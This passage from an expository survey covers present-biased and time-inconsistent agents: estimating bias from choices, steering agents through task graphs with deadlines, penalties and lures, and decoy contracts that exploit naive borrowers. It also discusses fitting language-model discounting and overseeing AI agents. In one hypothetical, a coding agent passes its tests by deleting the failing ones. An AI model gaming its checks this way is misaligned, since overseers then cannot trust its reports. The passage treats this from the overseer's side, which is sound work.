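Heidhues and Strack prove this in general. They unrealistically allow the observer to know the exact probability that the agent finishes in each period. They also assume that the net benefit of finishing is drawn independently from the same distribution each period. The chance that an agent who hasn't yet finished will do so then never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever its β, δ and β̂. Conversely, any pattern in which this chance never falls is consistent with any β and essentially any δ under some distribution of benefits, for both sophisticated and fully naive agents.

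A rush at the deadline is therefore not a sign of procrastination. In one of their examples, a consistent agent must finish within five periods, and in each period the value of finishing is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. In the fourth period, waiting is worth 0 on average, so the agent finishes if the value is positive, which is half the time. In the third, waiting is worth 1/4, because the next period's value is positive half the time and then averages 1/2. The agent therefore finishes only if the current value is above 1/4, a 37.5 percent chance. From the first period to the fifth, the agent's chances of finishing, if it hasn't already, are 26, 30, 37.5, 50 and 100 percent.

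Heidhues and Strack then imagined an analyst who knew these chances exactly, along with δ and the mean and variance of the values, but guessed the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the guess, the analyst estimated β to be between 0.56 and 0.82, although the true β was 1. The best-fitting model described a naive agent with a β of about 0.82.

The same difficulty arises with a parking fine that is due in ten days and costs $5 more if late. If the trouble of paying varies more for a sophisticated present-biased driver with a β of 0.7 than for a time-consistent driver, their chances of paying can differ by less than 1 percent on every day.

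This limit depends on hidden costs. The overseer of a software agent can sometimes log or set the time or computing power each step takes, and would then be in a better position than someone studying drivers. But the agent may still care about things the log doesn't record.

### Choices that reveal more

An analyst can learn more from how much an agent would pay, at each date, to be rid of the task. In the example of the two workers, today's payment alone doesn't distinguish them, because if the cost today is high, each would pay up to 3 to hand the job to someone else. But if the job could also have been done yesterday, the consistent worker would have paid 2.5 at the end of that day and the biased one only 2. Payments are therefore more informative when the task can be done over more periods. In Heidhues and Strack's setting, an analyst can infer almost nothing about β from such payments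 over five periods, but can estimate it closely with 20 if δ is known to be 1.

An observer can learn about an agent's discount curve by offering it the same choice at several delays. If a hyperbolic agent takes 16 today over 30 tomorrow, its discount parameter k is above 0.875 per day. If it also prefers 30 in two days to 16 in one, k is below 7 per day. An agent that sees distant rewards unclearly or doubts that they will arrive could make both choices without present bias, so the observer also has to control what the agent believes about the rewards.

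An agent's willingness to restrict or penalize itself can show whether it foresees its own reversals, which these choices cannot show. Heidhues and Strack describe a sophisticated agent with a β of 1/8 and a δ of 1 that has three chances to finish an optional task. At each chance, finishing is worth 1.5 with a probability of 3/4 and 0.25 otherwise. At the second, waiting is worth 1.19 on average, but the agent discounts this to 0.148, so it accepts even the 0.25.

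Now suppose the agent must pay a tax of 0.125 whenever it finishes. The two rewards fall to 1.375 and 0.125. On the second date, waiting is worth 1.06 but the agent values it at only 0.133. That is still more than 0.125, so the agent turns down the low reward and waits for a better one. This raises the average reward from waiting, as judged on the first date, from 1.19 to 1.30. The agent therefore welcomes a tax that it will certainly have to pay. An agent that believes it is time-consistent would never want its rewards reduced, whether or not that belief is correct.

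Refusing a commitment device proves much less than accepting one. Heidhues and Strack show that if the benefits vary independently with the same distribution at each date, even a sophisticated agent never wants an earlier deadline. In some other situations it does. For example, with a β of 1/2, a δ of 1 and costs of 0.9, 1 and 1.5 on three successive dates, it would like to rule out the third date because it knows it would otherwise wait until then. An observer who offers an agent a deadline therefore has to know how the costs will change before drawing any conclusion from the answer.

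### Discounting and short planning in language models

A language model that neglects the future in a game may give later rewards little weight, or it may fail to consider them at all. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents the Preference-Behavior Model, a method that estimates the two separately, along with what the language model values.

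The first part of the method scores outcomes. It has weights for money, for the gap between the two players' earnings and for the environment, and a further number for how the model divides its concern for money between itself and its partner. The second part describes how the model turns these values into choices:

- a discount factor δ, which multiplies the value of the next round;
- a probability ω (omega) that the model looks only at the current round;
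- the precision with which it picks the action that scores highest;
- a tendency to repeat or avoid its previous action;
- a probability that it picks an action at random.

Suppose a player who takes less from a shared stock loses 3 now and gains 5 in the next round. If δ is 0.5, the later gain counts as 2.5 and the player never holds back. If δ is 0.9, the gain counts as 4.5 and the player holds back whenever it looks ahead. If ω is 0.3, this second player looks ahead in 70 percent of rounds and takes as much as it can in the other 30 percent. Apart from random errors, then, a low δ makes a player short-sighted in every round, while a high ω makes it short-sighted only in some.

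The method uses exponential discounting, so it cannot represent a hyperbolic discounter. It also has no parameter for self-knowledge. The simulated player is naive about its own lapses, in the sense used in the first section, because when it looks ahead, it assumes that it will also look ahead in every later round, even if ω is high.

Abels and colleagues fitted the method to three open models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it was given. In every round, it received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In a public goods game, contributing tokens reduced the model's own earnings but increased the pair's total. In a collective-risk game, contributions below a threshold could reduce both players' earnings. In a common-pool game, both players drew on a stock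 that could collapse.

The researchers also gave the models 15 standard or newly designed tests of social and environmental preferences. In these tests, all three models gave another person's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff and usually less weight to the environment. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

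Short planning cannot fully explain the gap, because in the last round of all three games, with no later rounds to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. The tests did not measure discounting, so the result doesn't show that questions about money now or later would fail in the same way, but it is a reason to check them against behavior.

In another set of runs, the prompt specified what each model should value, using 23 sets of priorities. Fitting values and decision habits together predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming that a model planned perfectly for the values in its instructions. It also predicted them better than keeping those values fixed and fitting only the habits.

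Fits from one game, used without adjustment, usually predicted a model's choices in another game at least as accurately as assuming the model would follow its instructions perfectly. In a few cases they did slightly worse than that assumption, such as when the researchers used Muse Glimmer's play in the common-pool game to predict its play in the public goods game. Fits from the collective-risk game predicted choices in other games best.

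A fit can predict an agent's choices well and still attribute them to the wrong causes. A low contribution may come from indifference to the partner, from discounting or from looking only one round ahead, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting these together does not guarantee a unique answer. Their method also starts out favoring patient, far-sighted play, which matters most when the choices provide little evidence about how the agent treats the future. No rounds follow the last one, so the agent's choice there depends on its values and on how carefully it chooses. A change in behavior between earlier rounds and the last one is therefore some evidence about its discounting and planning.

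## Guiding a present-biased agent whose bias is not known

An overseer may have to guide an agent through a long task while knowing only roughly how present-biased it is. Most work on this problem uses a model from *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014), which represents a task as a graph. Each node is a state of progress, and each edge is a piece of work that takes some effort and leads from one state to another.

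The agent is naive, and δ is 1. At every node, it compares all the routes to the goal, counting the cost of the next edge in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It then takes the first edge of the route with the lowest discounted total. Reaching the goal earns a reward r, which the agent values at βr because the reward is never immediate. The agent quits if the discounted total of every remaining route exceeds βr.

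### A runner who changes plans

*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives the example of a runner who has two weeks to train for a race and receives a reward of 27 for finishing it. Each week the runner chooses an easy or a hard workout, and how much effort the race takes depends on both choices.

| Training | Week 1 | Week 2 | Race | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
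| Hard, hard | 3 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Easy, easy | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hard, easy | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Easy, hard | 1 | 9 | 16 | 26 |

Suppose β is 0.51. At the start, training hard throughout feels like 3 + 0.51 × 10 = 8.10 units of effort and training easy feels like 1 + 0.51 × 14 = 8.14, so the runner starts hard. A week later, another hard workout feels like 9 + 0.51 = 9.51, but an easy one feels like 1 + 0.51 × 16 = 9.16, so the runner switches. The race now takes 16 units of effort and the reward feels worth only 13.77, so the runner quits, having put in 4 units of effort and earned no reward.

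A runner with a β of 0.49 is slightly more biased but does better, training easily from the start and finishing at a total cost of 15. The same comparisons for other values of β give the following results:

| β | What the runner does | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.077 | Never starts | 0 |
| 0.077 to 0.481 | Trains easily, quits before the race | 2 |
| 0.481 to 0.5 | Trains easily, finishes | 15 |
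| 0.5 to 0.533 | Starts hard, switches, quits before the race | 4 |
| Above 0.533 | Trains hard, finishes | 13 |

A coach who knew only that β was between 0.47 and 0.53 could not predict whether the runner would finish.

An agent that cannot quit before reaching the goal can incur enormous losses. In the first section, an agent with β = 1/2 kept putting off a task whose cost grew by 80 percent each day. If waiting is free and the deadline is ten days away, that agent's cost is 357 times the minimum. Kleinberg and Oren prove that wherever the loss grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph must contain a large version of this structure, with a long series of states that each have their own path to the goal. A single step can raise the lowest remaining cost by a factor of at most 1/β, so a huge loss requires many such steps. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*,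 Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) confirmed Kleinberg and Oren's conjecture that this structure is the worst case.

Many tasks do not have this structure. Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2020), in *Present-Biased Optimization*, consider a reader who must cover a list of topics with as little reading as possible and always starts with the shortest book in the current plan. Finishing a book never makes the remaining topics harder to cover, so no book the reader chooses requires more reading than the best plan for the whole list. A reader who covers the list in k books therefore does at most k times the minimum reading. A designer should worry most about tasks that take more work when they are put off.

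### Deadlines and lures

Removing an option can help a present-biased agent finish. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes her 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two, and passing the course is worth 16 units to her. At first she plans to do one project in the second week and one in the third. In the second week, she weighs keeping to this plan at 4 + 4/2 = 6 and leaving both projects to the third week at 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she waits. In the third week, the two projects take 9 units of effort and she values the reward at only 8, so she drops the course.

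If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student finishes. By the same arithmetic, this deadline works for anyone with a β of at least 1/3, so the instructor does not need to know the student's exact bias. Without the deadline, nobody with a β below 0.5625 finishes.

The instructor only wants the student to finish. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, add a principal who also wants the agent to complete particular tasks along the way, and who knows its bias. Their example is a doctoral student with β = 1/3 and a reward of 24 for her degree, which feels like 8. She must first complete a project that costs 6. Three routes lead on from there:

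| Route | Costs after the first project | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2, 2, 2 | 12 |
| Direct | 1, 6 | 13 |
| Roundabout | 1, 3, 7 | 17 |

The direct and roundabout routes both include the project that costs 1. Her supervisor most wants her to do the cost-6 project at the end of the direct route.

She starts because the standard route seems to take 6 + 6/3 = 8 units of effort, which the reward just covers. After the first project, the standard route seems to take 3.33 and the direct route 3, so she switches to that. After the next project, finishing directly would take 6, but the roundabout route seems to take 3 + 7/3 = 5.33, so she switches again. She gets her degree after 17 units of effort, without doing the project her supervisor cares about.

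If the supervisor leaves her only the direct route, it seems to cost her 6 + 7/3 = 8.33 at the start, and she never begins. If he removes only the project that costs 3, she starts because she intends to take the standard route, then switches to the direct one and completes it.

This solution depends heavily on the supervisor knowing β. If β is above 1/2, the student keeps to the standard route, and if it is below 1/3, she doesn't start. A sophisticated student with β = 1/3 wouldn't start either, because she would foresee the switch. Belova and colleagues keep the reward fixed, but if the supervisor could raise it from 24 to 25, offering only the direct route would work for every β of at least 1/3. The lure lets him offer one unit less reward, but he needs a much better estimate of the student's bias.

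### Finding the right changes

The principal in the 2024 paper may delete up to k tasks or, in another version of the problem, add up to k tasks from a given list. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as k grows. With 100 tasks, there are about 75 million ways to delete five and 17 trillion ways to delete ten. Belova and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, even if the principal wants only one particular task done.

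The proof also covers β = 1, where the agent has no present bias, so present bias is not the source of the difficulty. The proof relies on a known hard problem, choosing which k roads to close to make the shortest route between two towns as long as possible. One deletion can change the cheapest route from many earlier nodes, so the principal cannot judge deletions one at a time. The problem becomes manageable if the principal can make only a few deletions and every route is short, or if routes split and rejoin in only a few places.

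In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) let the principal combine deletions and additions. In their example, an engineer with β = 1/2 is building a document-analysis agent, and his team lead wants him to evaluate it fully. When she removes a shortcut that skips the evaluation, he switches to another route that also skips it. She then adds a link from that route to the evaluation. After his first step, staying on the route seems to him to take 8 + 8/2 = 12 units of effort, while taking the link seems to take 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11, so he takes the link and completes the evaluation.

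Their main algorithm is efficient when the graph is close to a tree, meaning that routes seldom rejoin after splitting, and when the routes to the goal have few different total costs. For example, if each step costs a whole number from 0 to 5 and no route has more than 50 steps, there are at most 251 possible totals. The algorithm considers the possible values of the lowest remaining cost at each node and works out which changes would produce each value.

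Without a limit on the number of totals, the problem is NP-hard even on graphs that are almost trees, so probably no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. In the graph that Belova and colleagues use to prove this, the agent does the required task only if a tempting alternative has exactly the right cost. If the alternative costs more, the agent never sets off in that direction, and if it costs less, the agent takes it. The principal must choose deletions that leave costs adding up to an exact number. All of this assumes that the principal knows β, and an alternative that needs such exact costs would presumably be very sensitive to an error in β.

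### Goals and intermediate rewards

A designer who cannot change the task's structure may still be able to set its goals and split the reward. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) study agents that must make a certain amount of progress by a deadline to receive a reward. In their model, making twice as much progress in one period takes more than twice the effort.

In a small case of their model, an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has two days to do 3 units of work for a reward of 7, which feels like 3.5. Each day's effort is the square of the work done that day. The agent plans to do 1 unit today and 2 tomorrow. That effort feels like 1 + 4/2 = 3, which is less than 3.5, so it starts. The next day, the remaining work takes an effort of 4, which is more than 3.5, so it quits. It would have finished if the goal had been 2.8 units.

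Akagi and Kurashima prove that, for each δ, there is a threshold for β below which some combination of goal and reward will make the agent quit partway. A lower δ tends to raise this threshold, but an agent with β = 1 never quits partway at any δ.

The best way to divide a reward also depends on both numbers. In the two-day case with δ = 1, a single reward of 7 can obtain 2.81 units of work, while a reward of 3.5 each day obtains 2.65. With δ = 0.8, the daily rewards obtain slightly more work than the single reward, 2.37 units against 2.34. For tasks of 100 periods, Akagi and Kurashima find that the best spacing of rewards is very sensitive to δ over the range field studies suggest for people, 0.90 to 0.99.

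Sometimes an agent does the most work when it is given a goal it will never reach. It works toward the goal for a while, then quits and receives nothing. Such goals work best when β is low and δ is high. Akagi and Kurashima warn that repeated failure can damage an agent's confidence and its trust in the designer, and that the most biased agents may lose the most.

An earlier model by Akagi and other colleagues, with continuous time and hyperbolic discounting, leads to different advice. In that model, unreachable goals never help, and dividing the reward as finely as possible is always best. Akagi and Kurashima do not know exactly why the two models' results differ. A designer who doesn't know the shape of an agent's discount curve therefore has no generally best schedule to use.

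### Penalties that work for every β

Albers and Kraft let the designer add a penalty to any task, and ask how large the final reward must then be if the designer knows only that β lies in some set. For the runner with β = 0.51, a penalty of 0.5 on switching to an easy workout makes switching seem more burdensome (9.66) than continuing (9.51). With a slightly larger penalty and the same reward of 27, every runner with a β of at least 0.482 finishes.

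A designer who also adds a small penalty to the easy workout in the first week can get the runners with β = 0.49 and β = 0.51 to train hard both weeks with a reward of only about 19.4. The runner with β = 0.49 would need that much even if the designer knew its β, so in this case the uncertainty doesn't raise the reward needed.

Albers and Kraft define the price of uncertainty as a ratio of two rewards. The first is the reward needed when one set of penalties must work for every β the agent might have. The second is the reward needed for the hardest single β when the designer knows it. The ratio can be above 1 because one agent may need a lure that another would actually follow. Suppose a project has 28 steps, the first taking 2 units of effort and the others 1 each. After the first step, there is a two-step shortcut to the end that takes 4 units and then 18. The designer knows only that β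 is either 1/4 or 1/2.

- With β = 1/4, the agent starts because it plans to take the shortcut, which looks like 2 + 22/4 = 7.5. A reward of 30 just covers this. After the first step it prefers the main path, and it follows that path to the end.
- With β = 1/2, the agent takes the shortcut, then faces a cost of 18 for a reward that feels like 15, and quits. A penalty of just over 1 on the shortcut would keep it on the main path.

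A reward of 30 is therefore enough if the designer knows β. If the designer doesn't, the penalty that the second agent needs makes the shortcut look more costly to the first agent. The first agent then perceives the cost of starting now as slightly more than 7.75, so the reward must rise to about 31. In a family of similar projects, the price of uncertainty approaches 1.1.

This ratio never exceeds 2, whatever the graph and the set of possible biases. The proof starts with the most biased agent in the set, whose β is b. The designer finds the route that minimizes this agent's highest perceived cost, α. Penalties can only raise costs, so this agent needs a reward of at least α/b under any scheme. The same reward is enough for less biased agents on this route, because a step with an immediate cost of c and later costs of d requires a reward of c/β + d, which falls as β rises.

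The designer must then keep every agent either on this route or on detours that it will finish. The designer closes off every edge that is neither on the route nor on a chosen lowest-cost path to the goal with a very large penalty. The entrance to each remaining detour gets a penalty equal to the highest cost of any single step before the detour rejoins the route. An agent willing to accept that penalty will also be willing to take every step inside the detour.

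Each penalty along a cheapest route to the goal matches the cost of a different step on that route, so the penalties at most double its total cost. The route's perceived cost therefore also at most doubles, and a reward of 2α/b is enough for every agent in the set.

If β can change during the task, an agent may enter a detour while patient and become impatient inside it. The designer must therefore multiply the entrance penalties by max β/min β. By the same reasoning, the reward needed is at most (1 + max β/min β) times what the hardest fixed β requires. This factor is at most 3 if β varies between 0.4 and 0.8, and at most 11 if it varies between 0.1 and 1.

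Some such increase is unavoidable. Albers and Kraft construct a path of steps that cost 1 each, with shortcuts along most of its length. When the lowest β is 0.1 and the highest is 1, the path has 112 steps, and each shortcut costs 2 and then 10. A reward of 22 is enough for an agent whose β is always 0.1, because it always plans to take the next shortcut and never does. An agent whose β is always 1 takes the first shortcut, for a total cost of 12. But an agent whose β varies may enter a shortcut when its β is 1 and then face the cost of 10 when its β is 0.1, which requires a reward of 100. Making all the shortcuts unattractive doesn't help, because an agent with a β of 1 would then need a reward of more than 100 to start on the long path. An agent whose β varies therefore needs at least 4.5 times the reward that either fixed β requires.

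These factors leave out part of the extra reward that not knowing β can require, because they are relative to the reward for the most biased agent in the set. For the runner, that reward is 19.4 at β = 0.49 but 91 at β = 0.1. A designer who can estimate β from the agent's choices, as in the previous section, therefore gains most by ruling out very low values.

Even with a known β, finding the best penalties is NP-hard, though the proof's construction runs quickly and stays within the proven factor of 2. But the exact problem becomes easy if β varies and the agent may be completely unbiased at any moment. Such an agent may carry out any plan it makes, so lures are useless, and the designer only has to block every state where the most biased version of the agent would quit.

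Dividing a task into smaller pieces also helps when β is unknown. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task that takes 75 units of effort and earns a reward worth 100 units, with agents whose β is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the task is a single piece, only the 25 percent of agents with a β of at least 0.75 do it. If the designer splits it into a piece that takes 25 units and then one that takes 50, half of the agents finish. The best division into ten pieces raises the share to 87 percent. In each case, all the pieces require the same minimum β, so nobody starts and then gives up.

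### Long tasks for AI agents

In the 2026 paper, Belova and colleagues suggest that the problem they study matters for systems in which some software agents direct others, since the agents may be short-sighted or time-inconsistent. They do not test such agents, so applying these remedies to AI is an inference, and whether it holds depends on why the agent fails.

Removing options should carry over best. If a coding agent passes tests by deleting the ones that fail, its overseer can make the test files read-only, which stops the deletions whether the cause is impatience, error or a misread instruction. But the overseer will seldom know every route through a real task, so the agent may find another bad one, as the engineer did.

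Checkpoints can also help with ordinary errors, but only if someone inspects the work. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error at each of 100 steps. It finishes correctly only 37 percent of the time. A deadline halfway through can keep a present-biased agent from postponing work, but it doesn't reduce these errors. If somebody checks the work after every ten steps and has the agent redo any faulty part, the agent finishes after about 111 steps on average.

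Rewards and penalties work only if the agent takes them into account. Points offered in a prompt may not influence a language model, and a penalty cannot deter a mistake that the agent doesn't detect. Adding intermediate rewards during training is different because it changes what the agent learns to pursue. The agent might learn to collect those rewards and neglect the final goal.

The guarantee of a factor of 2 also fails for an agent that looks only ten steps ahead. Such an agent gives no weight to a reward at step 100, so doubling that reward has no effect, though a reward within the next ten steps might. The guarantee also would not have covered the agents in the marshmallow experiment that waited for many steps and then gave in, because present bias does not explain their choices.

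Letting β vary accounts for more erratic behavior, but only for choices that would look best under some β in the set. For example, a runner who trains easily in the first week would never switch to a hard workout in the second, because the perceived cost of switching, 9 + 16β, is higher than that of continuing, 1 + 13β, for every β. If an agent keeps making a choice like this, either the overseer has the costs wrong or something other than present bias is causing it.

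The overseer of a software agent can also test a remedy by restarting copies of the agent from the same point, some with a deadline or penalty and some without. If a penalty makes no difference even when it is well above what the possible values of β require, the overseer should look for another cause of the behavior before raising the penalty further.

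## Long contracts with agents who misjudge themselves

The penalties in the previous section had to work for an agent whose β the designer did not know. That agent was always fully naive, so the designer did not have to account for differences in how agents see themselves. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, treat β and the agent's own forecast of it, β̂, as separate unknowns. They study firms that lend to consumers who underestimate their own bias. As the contract gets longer, the harm from the bias shrinks toward zero even if the firms don't know β̂, but not if they don't know β.

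### A promise the agent never collects

A consumer has an income of 1 to spend over three dates, at zero interest. Spending c on one date brings satisfaction √c. The consumer has β = 1/2 and δ = 1 but expects to be unbiased from tomorrow on (β̂ = 1). Firms compete, so they make no profit.

With a rigid contract that fixes all three amounts, the consumer would choose 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which feels worth 1.22 at date 1. But a firm can attract the consumer with a contract that leaves a choice open at date 2. Gottlieb and Zhang's conditions lead to this one:

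| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the consumer expects to take | 4/9 | 0 | 25/9 | 29/9 |
| Option the consumer takes | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1 |

At date 1 the consumer expects to wait for the 25/9, because an unbiased person would get 5/3 from waiting and only 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 from the other option. The contract therefore seems worth 2/3 + ½ × 5/3 = 1.5, and the consumer signs it. At date 2, both options feel worth 5/6, since waiting gives ½ × 5/3 and the other option gives 2/3 + ½ × 1/3. With a tiny bonus to break the tie, the consumer takes the other option, and the firm never pays the 25/9 that made the contract attractive.

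The decoy makes the consumer save more. For each unit of satisfaction the firm provides at date 2, the consumer will give up two units promised for date 3, so the firm can make the decoy two units larger. At date 1 the consumer gives those two units half weight. The contract therefore gives satisfaction at date 2 full weight, as if the consumer had no bias, and only satisfaction at date 3 gets half weight.

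In a longer contract, the firm repeats this at every date. Each time, the consumer takes the money and expects to start waiting at the next date. Spending is level at every date except the last, when it is too low. The next table shows the loss for δ = 0.9, an income of 1 per period and an interest rate that exactly offsets the discounting.

| Periods | Loss, naive consumer | Loss, sophisticated consumer |
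|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 3.6% |

In this setting, self-knowledge makes the consumer worse off. A sophisticated consumer recognizes the decoy and takes a rigid contract, which favors date 1 however long it runs, so the loss never falls below about 3.5 percent.

Earlier models usually had only three periods and gave more pessimistic results. In *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) found that a borrower who even slightly mispredicts its bias borrows too much, delays repayment and pays the penalty. They concluded that banning large, abrupt penalties can help.

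### Whose welfare, and when

These losses are measured by the consumer's long-run preferences, which leave out β, but the consumer signs the contract based on date-1 preferences, which include it. At date 1, the amounts the consumer actually gets (4/9, 4/9 and 1/9) are worth 1.17 to it, less than the 1.22 from the rigid contract. The consumer therefore signs a contract it would have turned down had it known the outcome, even though the contract is better by its long-run preferences.

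The result depends on which preferences are used to judge the outcome. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model a consumer whose patience varies from day to day and who overestimates how often it will be patient. In their simplest case, the firms know that the consumer will always be impatient, and they offer much the same decoys. But this consumer's preferences are consistent, so Chatterjee and Garrett judge the outcome by its actual impatience. By that measure, the consumer spends too late, and the inefficiency persists in long contracts.

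An efficient contract can still be a bad deal for the consumer, because the firm can take the gain. If a single firm makes the offer and the consumer's alternative is the rigid contract, the firm can promise just enough to make its contract seem equally good and keep 0.32 of the income of 1. Measured by long-run preferences, the consumer then gets 1.38, compared with 1.63 from the rigid contract. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that even in very long contracts, a monopolist leaves the consumer worse off than it could have been elsewhere.

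### Why only one kind of ignorance does harm

In the example, the consumer expects to wait if β̂ × 5/3 is more than 2/3 + β̂ × 1/3, which is true for every β̂ above 1/2. The rest of the calculation uses only the true β, so the firm can offer the same contract to every consumer who has this bias and underestimates it even slightly, without knowing the exact value of β̂. Sophisticated consumers know they would take the money at date 2, so they prefer the rigid contract. The firm can therefore offer both contracts without knowing which consumers are sophisticated.

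The firm would lose money on an unbiased consumer, who would sign the same contract, actually wait for the 25/9, and collect 29/9 on an income of 1. Anyone whose true β is above 1/2 would do the same. The firm therefore has to shrink the decoy to make the contract for biased consumers less attractive to the others, and a smaller decoy does less to protect later spending.

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Supplement to "Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents"*, analyze consumers with two levels of bias, under a standard restriction on what firms infer from unexpected offers. The less biased consumer gets the contract it would have had anyway, and the more biased consumer gets the best contract that the less biased one will not want. If the less biased consumer has no bias at all, applying their conditions to the example gives the biased consumer about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03, with a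 decoy of 0.64 at date 3. The long-run loss rises from 3.8 to 18 percent, and they prove that a loss of this kind does not vanish in longer contracts.

Decoys also fail if the consumer can deal with several firms at once. At date 2, another firm would lend against the first firm's promise of 25/9, so the consumer would keep that promise and borrow, and the first firm would have to pay. Firms therefore stop offering decoys, and the consumer has to save unaided. In the example, it spends 2/3, then 4/15, then 1/15, for a long-run loss of 8 percent. If the consumer is free to leave for another firm but can have only one contract at a time, the loss still vanishes, measured against the best plan that the consumer would never want to leave.

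The result reverses when the contract covers work instead of spending. Suppose a naive agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 owes 7 units of work over three dates, and its disutility at each date is the square of the work it does. The contract that attracts it requires 1 unit at date 1, and the agent expects a hard day of about 3.5 units at date 2 to finish the job. At date 2 it prefers to do 2 units and leave 4 for the end. Its total disutility is 21, compared with 17.6 for a sophisticated agent and 16.3 for an even split. A longer contract makes this worse because the work doubles at every date, and over 30 dates total disutility is about ten times the minimum.

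### Menus that sort agents by self-knowledge

A principal can also use a menu of contracts to find out how well agents know themselves. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, give the example of a casino. A visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After playing, the visitor would pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers two deals:

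- every game costs $6;
- one game is free, and ten more cost $49.99.

A naive visitor picks the free game, plans to stop after it, and ends up paying $49.99. A sophisticated visitor picks the deal at $6 a game because continuing would be too expensive, and choosing this seemingly worse deal reveals that they know they would otherwise keep playing.

Eliaz and Spiegler measure naivety by θ, the probability an agent assigns to its tastes staying the same, when in fact they will change. The most profitable menu divides agents at some value of θ. Those below it all take the same contract, which commits them to their original plan. Those above it take contracts that extract more than they were willing to pay at the start, and the principal earns more from more naive agents. In another casino example, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff is 5/6, and the casino learns from a visitor's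 choice of contract only whether their θ is above or below it.

All of this depends on the principal disagreeing with the agents' forecasts. If it agreed with each agent's forecast, it would offer everyone the same contract, with no trap in it.

### Does wanting commitment show self-knowledge?

In theory, only an agent that foresees its own lapses would pay to restrict itself. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. Between 32 and 64 percent accepted the condition, depending on the number of visits required. Under the theory, this would suggest that many of them foresaw their own lapses, but people don't fit the theory so neatly.

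But the researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34 percent accepted. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Few people can need help with both, so some of the demand for commitment must come from misjudging the offer, or perhaps from a wish to please.

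Carrera and colleagues had a better measure of whether people know their own bias. Someone who expects to go to the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8, and if they would pay more than that, they value being pushed to go. By this measure people did know something about their bias, and on average they valued each extra visit at $1.78 to $3.00. But the measure was unrelated to who accepted the contracts. The researchers estimate an average β of 0.55, while people believed theirs was 0.84. Telling people about their past attendance, and that members tend to overestimate it, made them more aware of their bias and *less* likely to commit to going more, which is reasonable because someone who knows they may fail has good reason not to make $80 depend on succeeding.

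People who commit themselves often choose badly, too. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Fifty-five percent failed to keep to the plan and lost money, possibly because the penalties were too small to hold them to it. Anett John, the economist who ran the experiment, argues that people who only partly understand their bias often choose the wrong contract.

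This result weakens the test suggested earlier for language-model agents, which treated willingness to pay for a lock as the sign of foresight. The useless lock in that test is therefore essential as a control, the role that contracts to go to the gym less often served here. An overseer could also adapt the gym researchers' measure by asking an agent how many steps it expects to complete and how much it would give up for a small bonus on each.

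### An overseer in the firm's place

None of this work concerns software, so applying it to AI systems is an inference, and several things stand in the way.

An overseer may have no suitable decoy to offer. The agent must value the decoy and believe it would get it, and a language model may care about neither money nor points. *Corrigendum* (Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023), a correction to the original theorem, shows that if the agent's satisfaction has a ceiling, it may also be impossible to promise a large enough reward. The decoy in the example must bring a satisfaction of 5/3, so a ceiling of 1.5 would rule it out. Competing firms then have no stable contract, though a lone overseer could still offer a smaller, less effective decoy.

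The agent may also learn to predict its own choices. With four dates and otherwise the same numbers, the decoy at date 2 is a promise of about 6.2 at the end. If the agent realizes at date 2 that it will take the money at date 3 as well, the option it was supposed to take looks worth 0.97 instead of 1.25. It then chooses the decoy instead, and the principal owes more than six times the agent's income. Partial learning does no damage, because any β̂ above 1/2 leaves the agent's forecast unchanged. The contract fails only when the agent no longer misjudges itself at all.

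It is hard to say how soon an agent would learn that it misjudges itself. Chatterjee and Garrett point out that a naive agent repeatedly finds it has preferences it had ruled out, while an agent that only thought impatience unlikely has no such reason to revise its view of itself. The offer could also be a clue, since an agent might wonder why anyone would promise 29/9 on an income of 1. Eliaz and Spiegler have to assume that agents either don't realize the principal knows better or think its knowledge doesn't apply to them. A language model that starts every session without a record has little chance to learn from its mistakes, and the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behavior poorly even when shown how they had behaved before.

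An agent that serves several principals is like a consumer with several lenders. If one principal promises it computing time next week, the agent may be able to trade that promise to another principal for computing time today. To prevent this, an overseer would have to make such promises non-transferable and know what the other principals are offering.

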